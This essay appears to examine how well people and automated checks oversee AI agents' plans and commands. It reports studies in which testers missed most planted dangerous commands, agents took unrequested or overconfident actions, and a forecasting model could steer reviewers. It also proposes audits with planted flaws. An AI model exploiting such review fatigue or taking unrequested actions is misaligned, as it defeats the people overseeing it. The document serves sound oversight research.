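A less accurate forecaster can still be valuable to a group if their errors differ from those of the other members. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a study by Abels and Lenaerts in which mixed groups of people and language models outperformed groups of only people or only models. The models were more accurate individually, while the people's answers were more diverse. The paper also cites an experiment in which showing language models the median human forecast improved the models' accuracy by 17% to 28%.

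When a reviewer can only accept or override a forecast that a plan is sound or flawed, overriding improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. Suppose the forecasts are right for 90 of 100 plans. The reviewer overrides 20 forecasts, correcting 6 of the 10 mistakes but also reversing 14 correct forecasts. Accuracy drops from 90% to 82%.

The hospital may still be better off. Suppose all 20 overrides were refusals of plans that the forecast had labelled as sound, and that approving a flawed plan does 10 units of harm while refusing a good one does 1. The manager then prevented 60 units of harm by refusing six flawed plans and caused 14 by refusing 14 good ones. An auditor who judged the manager on accuracy alone would wrongly conclude that the overrides did more harm than good.

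When an agent forecasts better than its reviewer, the reviewer can still help by supplying facts the agent lacks, such as a contractor's recent changes to a table, and by judging whether a possible harm is acceptable. Estimating the same probability from the same information adds little. But the hospital must first establish that its agent is the better forecaster. AI systems' skill at predicting public events isn't enough to show this, since agents have been badly overconfident about their own work.

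### Approving an agent's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) asked 248 people to supervise an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as paying a credit card bill. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old. It wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Depending on their randomly assigned group, people could edit the plan, correct the agent's actions, do both or do neither.

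Three of the six plans looked reasonable but were flawed. For example, one task required the agent to buy euros and then sell dollars, but the plan put both transactions in one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it skipped a transaction.

In a study by He and colleagues, people said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Among the 127 who couldn't edit the plans, the study's figures work out to an average of 87% trusting a plan, whether it was sound or flawed.

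Some of the trust in flawed plans was justified. Without any help, the agent completed the credit card task 78% of the time despite an imperfect plan. But for a trip to Japan, it usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, even though the plan was correct. The table shows how often the agent produced a correct result in three of the tasks and across all six.

| Task | Plan | No involvement | Correct actions only | Edit plan only | Both |
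|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Weekday alarm | Sound | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| All six tasks | Mixed | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing plans fixed a few of the currency exchanges but damaged alarm plans that were already correct. Correcting actions helped with the trip, where the mistake appeared only after the plan was finished. Neither made people better at judging what to trust, and both made the work more demanding. People with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the final result was correct.

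The participants had little at stake beyond a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. They also had to follow an unfamiliar format, in which a missing detail could break the plan. A hospital manager who knows the database should have more at stake and less trouble with the format. But a newer agent will make fewer obvious mistakes, so the remaining flaws in its plans may be harder to see.

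### Approving an agent's commands

Many agents also ask for permission while they carry out a plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approved 97% of requests to run individual commands but rejected 39% of the plans it presented.

These rates suggest that people look harder at plans, but they don't show how many flaws people catch. If 97% of the commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. A user may also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach. To measure how often people catch flaws, researchers need to test them on requests known to be dangerous.

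Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. A separate AI classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and did equally well throughout the session.

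Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the check disagreed, so the full overlap can be worked out:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5.2% (6 of 116) of those it missed. If both had reviewed every command and either could stop it, together they would have caught 89.6%, barely more than the check alone. The testers weren't relying on the check, so complacency about it can't explain why they did worse on the commands it missed. Some commands were probably harder to recognise as dangerous. People who knew that the check had already passed a command might have caught even fewer.

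The test environment was artificial. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it was damaged, so people protecting a real database might be more careful. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, to support a decision to make the automated check the default. It doesn't report how many safe commands the check blocked in this test, and a check can catch most harmful commands by also blocking many safe ones.

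Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This evidence is weaker because users weren't randomly assigned to either method and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

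Many users also stop approval requests from appearing. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved commands automatically, and nearly all of those rules allowed almost any command. An organisation that counts only the requests people answered will therefore overestimate how much people review.

In the hospital, the data manager might read the migration plan closely and then get 60 approval requests while the agent carries it out. The request to wipe the old server would come near the end, when the manager is probably paying the least attention.

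For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such decisions. How closely the practitioners looked depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. These approvals could affect later agents through a possible feedback loop, described by Mitchell and colleagues, in which training on people's responses reinforces poor oversight.

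### Asking less often

If people tire of approval requests, an organisation could send them fewer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared two ways of doing this with asking about every action. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of those actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

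One group approved every action. A second used an automatic reviewer, which allowed some actions and passed the rest to the person. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Method | Requests per person | Unrequested actions stopped | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
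| Automatic review first | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| User-written rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The automatic reviewer sent all seven unrequested actions to the person for a final decision. Removing eight routine requests didn't make people noticeably better at catching those seven, and the result doesn't show how well the reviewer would have done alone.

The rules did worst because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions the agent asked them about. People explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Some approved an action after saying before the simulation that the agent should never do it. It isn't clear from Yan's data why people with rules approved more, and some of those who wanted stricter limits had chosen "never" and so received no request.

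Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, but the result was similar when these participants were excluded. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the rules group and the group that approved every action remained statistically significant. All three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, so asking reviewers whether they feel in control is a poor substitute for measuring which actions they stop.

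People stopped the agent far more often in Yan's simulation than in Anthropic's test. The simulation's requests were in everyday language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions went too far, so people were often reminded to be careful. In Anthropic's test, the one planted command came among routine requests. The two rates also measure different things, because approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake. For example, most people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which they may well have wanted.

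### Whether training helps

People with suitable training may be better at rejecting wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer.

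In the easier trials, where the aircraft's features were visible, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following the AI's advice when it was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for differences such as accuracy in practice rounds. As a share of all easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, the estimates for following wrong advice were 3.9% and 9.0%. Cadets were no better than the public at using correct advice, which both groups failed to follow in about 45% of these trials. This could reflect distrust of the AI or confidence in their first answer.

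The cadets also changed their answers more often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when they heard that testing was still under way (4.6%). The public changed theirs about equally often, in 11.7% and 11.4% of cases. A record of an agent's past forecasts can help only if the reviewer responds to it, as the cadets seem to have responded to the information about testing.

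Training may not be the cause. The cadets differ from the public in other ways, and the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 but the cadets in 2025, when people had much more experience of AI. The cadets were also identifying aircraft, a task close to their profession, so the result may not apply to people who approve plans outside their expertise.

### Approving with a forecast in view

Few studies show the person approving a plan a forecast of its consequences. Participants in the study by He and colleagues saw the steps of a plan, Anthropic's testers saw a command, and Yan's participants read a description of each action. None of them saw a probability that the action would succeed or cause harm. Participants in the study by Schoenegger and colleagues could get forecasts from their assistants but had no plan to approve.

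It is therefore unclear how much a forecast of 97% would change the data manager's catch rate. A forecast that high might make the manager less careful, while a low one might draw attention to a plan the manager would otherwise have approved. Results from other tasks make both effects plausible but can't provide the values of *c*₀ and *c*₁ in the earlier break-even formula (the reviewer's catch rates without a forecast and after a reassuring one).

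A direct test would give reviewers the same plans, some with known flaws, and randomly vary whether they see no forecast, an accurate one or an inflated one. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of flawed plans without a forecast and 40% with an inflated one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the test would need about 97 reviews of flawed plans in each group, and more if the same people review many plans. If only one plan in ten is flawed, to keep the work realistic, each group would need about 970 reviews in total.

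## Designing the review and deciding which plans may pass

The hospital has no direct test of how forecasts affect reviewers, so it has to choose a review design based on partial evidence and then test that design on its own staff.

### Judging before seeing the forecast

One easy change is to hide the forecast at first. The data manager reads the plan, writes down a probability of success and the most likely way for the plan to fail, and only then sees the agent's forecast of 97%. Researchers call such designs *cognitive forcing functions* because they make people think before they can accept a machine's answer.

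*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the best-known test, a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard. People looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw each suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it. The table shows how often people correctly identified the main source of carbohydrates.

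| What people saw | All questions | Questions where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestion after a forcing step | 57% | 27% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions, and it didn't reduce overall accuracy. But the three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first is better than a 30-second wait. People who already enjoy effortful thinking gained the most. Participants also disliked the extra steps, and people doing routine work may abandon a system that requires them.

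Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of manipulation in AI conversations, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on their judgements.

Reviewers can also become attached to their first judgement and defend it, as may have happened to the people in Ming's pilot study who used AI to check their own guess. Recording the first judgement is still worth the few minutes it takes, because an auditor can then see how far the forecast moves the reviewer. If the manager writes 85%, sees 97% and settles on 96%, they have moved 11 of the 12 points towards the agent's figure. Over many plans, the auditor can compare the first and revised judgements with the outcomes to see which were closer.

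### Asking what the plan assumes

Another forcing design has reviewers answer questions about the plan itself. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans for five writing tasks and the drafts that followed from them. Three of the plans contained one planted error each. One group had to identify the assumptions behind at least one step of the plan. A second group answered "what if" questions about a step failing or changing, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

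The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans. The difference was significant compared with the "what if" group but not with the group given no questions, so the experiment doesn't show that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. In it, the odds of a correct judgement were less than half as high for people who looked for assumptions as for people with no questions. The adjusted figures exactly reverse the raw order of the four groups and also reverse which tasks were harder. Accidentally fitting the model to wrong answers instead of right ones would produce this pattern, but Ghosh and colleagues don't report such a mistake.

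Interviews in the same study suggest how the question could help. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking. When asked about assumptions, they went back to one step and noticed that the AI was relying on information it didn't have. A data manager who asks what the overnight copy assumes about date fields might find the damaged field the same way. Asking takes little effort, so the hospital could try it, provided it measures the effect.

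### Ranges and reasons against the plan

A forecast could also include a range and the strongest argument against the plan. Instead of "97%", the manager would read that clinics will probably lose one to six hours and that the most likely failure is a table with dates in an old format.

Ranges are useful only if they are wide enough, and the ranges for treasuries in the Freeciv experiment were far too narrow. Beside each range, the hospital should print how often past results fell outside it, for example "downtime exceeded the top of the range in 6 of the last 20 migrations". Stating uncertainty isn't enough by itself. Buçinca and colleagues also told people how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure, and detected no benefit over an explanation alone.

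*AI Watchdog* cites evidence that explanations can make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. *AI Watchdog* reports that across that paper's five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

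Each reason against the plan should therefore come with a quick check. For example, instead of "data quality may vary," which the manager can't easily check, the agent could write "table 14 has dates in two formats; sort it by date to see them," which takes a minute to confirm. The main objection is that the agent chooses which reasons to list, so it could offer three harmless ones and look balanced. The hospital could ask a fresh copy of the model to argue for refusing the plan, although neither copy will mention the patient transport list if neither has information about it.

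### A forecaster with nothing to gain

The hospital can also have forecasts made by a system other than the agent that proposed the plan. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, which would not pursue goals in the world. One part would develop theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. As a guardrail, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action causes harm and block the action if that chance exceeded a limit set by people.

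This approach is appealing because training would reward the system for explaining data and give it no incentive to please reviewers. The system would also consider many theories at once. If some theories that fit the data predict lost bookings and others don't, the forecast should reflect that disagreement rather than follow whichever theory looks best.

A hospital can get part of this benefit now by hiring a second supplier whose payment doesn't depend on approvals. It shouldn't tell the supplier's model the approval threshold or which plan the agent prefers. The Gujarat experiment is a good precedent, since auditors there reported more honestly when the plants no longer chose or paid them.

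Even if the second model's incentives are independent of the agent's, it can still make the same errors, since models from different companies share many mistakes. It needs direct access to the database tables, because relying on the agent's summary could add to the shared errors. That access costs money and exposes patient data to another supplier. The hospital should also score the second model's forecasts on rehearsals of refused plans, so that the model can't improve its score by steering the manager towards plans whose outcomes are easy to predict.

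### Base rates from outside

Before anyone reads the agent's forecast, the records officer could look up how often comparable plans succeeded. Suppose 34 of 40 overnight copies at similar hospitals lost no records. The base rate is 85%, with an interval of about 71% to 93%. Looking this up takes little effort, and in the software experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, the base rate would have been a better forecast than the agents' own.

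The manager can then treat the agent's forecast as a test result. Suppose the agent gives a reassuring forecast to 90% of sound plans and 40% of flawed ones. A reassuring forecast is then 2.25 times as likely for a sound plan as for a flawed one. The base rate of 85% gives odds of 34 to 6, or about 5.7 to 1, that a plan is sound. Multiplying by 2.25 gives about 12.8 to 1, so the agent's forecast of 97% raises the manager's estimate from 85% to only 93%. If the agent picked the best of many plans, the hospital should first correct the forecast for that selection.

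The weak point is deciding which plans count as comparable. An agent could choose a group that makes its plan look safer, such as migrations of small, tidy databases, so the records officer should define the group before seeing the forecast. Records from other hospitals may also leave out refused plans or unnoticed failures. A base rate is the same for every plan in the group, so the manager can't learn from it that tonight's database has a damaged table.

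### Fewer approvals, placed before irreversible steps

Anthropic's test showed that reviewers tend to catch less as they work through a long series of requests. An alternative is to ask them less often and choose carefully when to ask.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculated when people should check an agent's work. They first watched eight people supervise agents. The participants commonly checked the result, searched back through the steps if it looked wrong, corrected the first mistake and waited while the agent redid everything after it. Checking more often shortens the search and leaves less work to redo, but wastes time on steps that went well.

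Their model uses the agent's chance of getting each step right and the time each of these activities takes. It works backwards from the last step to find the schedule with the lowest expected time. In one five-step example, the first two steps are 70% reliable and the others are 85% to 90% reliable. Someone who has just checked step 1 should check again after steps 2, 3 and 5. The model therefore schedules more checks around unreliable steps than a fixed interval would.

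Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people and a simulated agent. It cut the average time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end. Nearly all the gain came from early errors, where the time fell by about 29%. For errors near the end, the extra checks added 4.5% to the time. Each check took 38% less time because people had fewer steps to think about, and 81% of participants preferred the schedule. The experiment didn't include a group that checked every step.

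The model counts only time and assumes that a person who checks a step always recognises an error. But in the preliminary study, people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Zhou and colleagues leave money, irreversible harm and compulsory checks to future work. A schedule built only to save time could skip checking the command that wipes the old server, because agents rarely get that command wrong.

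The hospital needs a separate rule for steps it can't undo. Suppose there is a 2% chance that bookings are already missing when the agent asks to wipe the old server. A careful check would find the problem half the time, and losing the bookings would do as much harm as losing 20,000 staff hours. The check saves 0.02 × 0.5 × 20,000, or 200 hours on average, so it is well worth spending an afternoon on.

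Fewer approvals make each one more important, and a person approving a large plan can't foresee every change the agent will make. Two approvals would suit the migration better than one or sixty. The manager would approve the plan at the start. After the records officer has compared the new database with the sealed backup, the manager would decide whether to wipe the old server.

### Replacing the human check with an automated one

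If people miss most of the dangerous requests, an organisation might let software decide instead. Anthropic's classifier stopped more than six times as many planted commands as the paid testers did, and it was not subject to fatigue. This is a strong argument for automating decisions about routine commands.

Plans are harder to judge than single commands, and a model that understands failures may still be poor at preventing them. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested both skills in a simulated back office for an online shop. In one test, a model read a complete failed run and proposed one action that would have fixed it. In the other, it watched a run unfold, saw each irreversible action (such as a refund) before it happened, and could replace one of them. The researchers then restored the simulation to that moment and let the original agent continue. They also replayed the agent's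 original action, so the model got no credit for runs that would have recovered anyway.

GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at fixing failures afterwards, but it scored 14.5 points lower when it had to act live on the same runs, and it was the weakest of five live supervisors. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, was one of the two best live supervisors. The hospital should therefore choose an automated check by testing it on pending decisions, rather than by its general ability or how well it explains past incidents.

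The other technical concern is that models may share blind spots. Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures, five of which no model could fix. If each model had an independent 30% chance of fixing each failure, the expected number of failures that all 13 missed would be less than one. This only hints at shared blind spots, because some of the five may have been impossible to fix with a single action. But an automated check with a blind spot will miss the same problem in every plan of the same kind, while human reviewers' lapses vary more from day to day.

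An automated monitor can also point out decisions for a person to judge. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested eight models in this role on software projects. In one experiment, the researchers changed how the software behaved without making any existing test fail, and the models had to find the changes and the evidence for them. The best scores on the three measures ranged from about 0.6 to 0.73 out of 1. Organising the evidence into linked groups usually helped. A monitor gives the reviewer something specific to check, but it may draw attention away from any decision it misses.

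Accountability is harder to automate because someone has to decide whether a small risk to cancer appointments is acceptable, and patients need a person who can answer for that decision. But making the data manager responsible for flaws they had little chance of catching protects the hospital's reputation more than its patients. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, warns that oversight becomes a mere "signature" when reviewers can no longer do the work themselves. It recommends regular practice without the AI and proof that reviewers can override it.

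The evidence favours having an automated check review routine commands, while people review irreversible steps and decide what harm is acceptable. A named manager should be accountable for the check's measured catch rate. Reviewers could also judge one plan in ten without a forecast, which would maintain their skills and show how many flaws they catch without forecasts.

### What EU law asks about automation bias

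Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as amended in July 2026). Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on their output. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

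Article 14's duty on automation bias concerns awareness, and it doesn't set a minimum catch rate or require organisations to measure one. Awareness may not be enough, since even the trained physicians in Qazi's trial did worse when the recommendations contained errors. A hospital could warn its data manager about automation bias and still have a review that stops few bad plans.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include sorting emergency patients by urgency, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that only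 moves a booking database probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so the hospital would have to follow the requirements voluntarily.

### Testing reviewers with planted flaws

The most direct way to measure a reviewer is to submit plans with known flaws and reassuring forecasts. The auditor then knows from the start which flaws the reviewer should catch, whereas auditors who wait for real failures learn about few of them, often months later.

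1. *Create the flaws.* Past incidents are the best source. Ghosh and colleagues used four types that also suit migrations: a missing step, an unnecessary step, a wrong step and steps in the wrong order.
2. *Confirm that each flaw is real.* Sun and colleagues wrote a special test for each planted change, which passed without the change and failed with it, while the ordinary tests passed either way. The hospital could run each altered plan on a copy of the database and confirm that bookings disappear even though the row count still matches.
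3. *Get the forecasts.* The agent forecasts each altered plan as if it were an ordinary one. Plans that receive a warning count towards the forecast's catch rate. Only plans with a reassuring forecast go to the reviewers, because the test has to measure what reviewers do after the forecast has missed a flaw.
4. *Mix the planted plans into ordinary work.* They should look like any other plan, with the same files available. A lock outside the agent's control must prevent them from running if a reviewer approves them.
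5. *Count refusals of sound plans too.* A reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate.

Reviewers should know that the hospital runs such tests, but not which plans are planted. If managers use the results to punish individuals, reviewers will protect themselves by rejecting more plans that are sound.

The tests can make reviewers more careful. Suppose 952 of 1,000 real plans a year arrive with reassuring forecasts, and 32 of those 952 are flawed. Adding 60 flawed test plans raises the flawed share from about 3% to 9%, so the measured catch rate may be higher than the true one. Spreading the test plans over two years would reduce this effect but delay the results. The auditor should also give some of the test plans to other reviewers with the forecast hidden, for the comparison described earlier.

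### One audit, worked through

The numbers in this example audit are invented. A group of hospitals approves plans from the same agent, and the hospitals' records show that 8% of the agent's plans are flawed. The auditor creates 150 flawed plans. The forecast gives a warning for 90 and misses 60, or 40%. Reviewers see those 60 with their reassuring forecasts and stop 18, or 30%. With 60 plans, the 95% interval for the reviewers' catch rate runs from about 20% to 43%.

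For every 1,000 real plans, the calculation is:

- 1,000 × 0.08 = 80 flawed plans
- 80 × 0.40 = 32 that the forecast misses
- 32 × 0.70 = 22.4 that the reviewers also miss

About 22 flawed plans therefore pass if reviewers refuse every plan with a warning. Suppose all 920 sound plans also pass. If approving a sound plan gains *G* compared with refusing it, and approving a flawed plan loses *L*, approval is worthwhile only when 920 × *G* is more than 22.4 × *L*. This means the loss from a flawed plan must be less than about 41 times the gain from a sound one.

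| Reviewers' catch rate | Flawed plans that pass, per 1,000 | Approval pays if a flawed plan costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (low end of the interval) | 25.6 | 36 times the gain |
| 30% (measured) | 22.4 | 41 times the gain |
| 43% (high end of the interval) | 18.2 | 50 times the gain |

With no checks, 80 flawed plans would pass and the limit would be 11.5. The forecast alone raises the limit to about 29, and adding the reviewers raises it to 41. The reviewers therefore help even though they miss 70% of the flaws that reach them.

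The interval in the table covers only one source of uncertainty. The forecast's miss rate came from 150 plans, so it could plausibly be as high as 48%. If it were that high and the reviewer catch rate were 20%, the limit would fall to about 30. If checks also stop one sound plan in ten, the measured limit falls from 41 to 37. The intervals also treat every review as independent, but if one careful person made most of the 18 catches, the result depends on who is reviewing that day.

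### Which plans should not pass this way

The auditor can now compare particular plans with the limit. A routine update might save two staff hours if it works and take 30 to repair if it doesn't. Its ratio of 15 is well below 36, the low end of the interval, so the existing review is good enough. A migration might save 200 hours but do damage equivalent to 20,000 if it destroys bookings. Its ratio of 100 is above even the high end of 50, so a reassuring forecast and this review aren't enough to justify approval. A ratio of 45 falls inside the interval, so the audit can't show whether the review is good enough for a plan with that ratio. The group should treat such plans as too risky until further tests narrow the interval.

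Different kinds of plan also need separate limits. The 8% flaw rate is an average, and migrations may be flawed more often than updates. If 20% of migrations are flawed and the catch rates stay the same, 56 flawed migrations pass for every 800 sound ones, and the limit falls to about 14. A group that applied the overall limit of 41 would approve migrations that lose more than they gain.

Some plans should not pass this way whatever the calculation shows. If a failure could kill someone or destroy the only copy of patients' records, many small savings don't make up for it. The audit also doesn't support approving a new kind of plan for which the group has no failure rate or planted tests. The same applies when the reviewer's only information comes from the agent, because flaws in the agent's account will affect both checks.

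Instead of refusing the plan, the hospital could improve its review or change the plan. To justify approving a plan with a ratio of 100 at the original 8% flaw rate, reviewers would have to catch about 71% of the flaws that the forecast misses, more than twice the share the audit measured. Changing the plan may be easier. If the hospital keeps the old server running for a month and the records officer compares the two databases before anyone wipes that server, a flaw might take 2,000 hours to repair instead of 20,000. That would lower the ratio to 10, below even the stricter limit for migrations.
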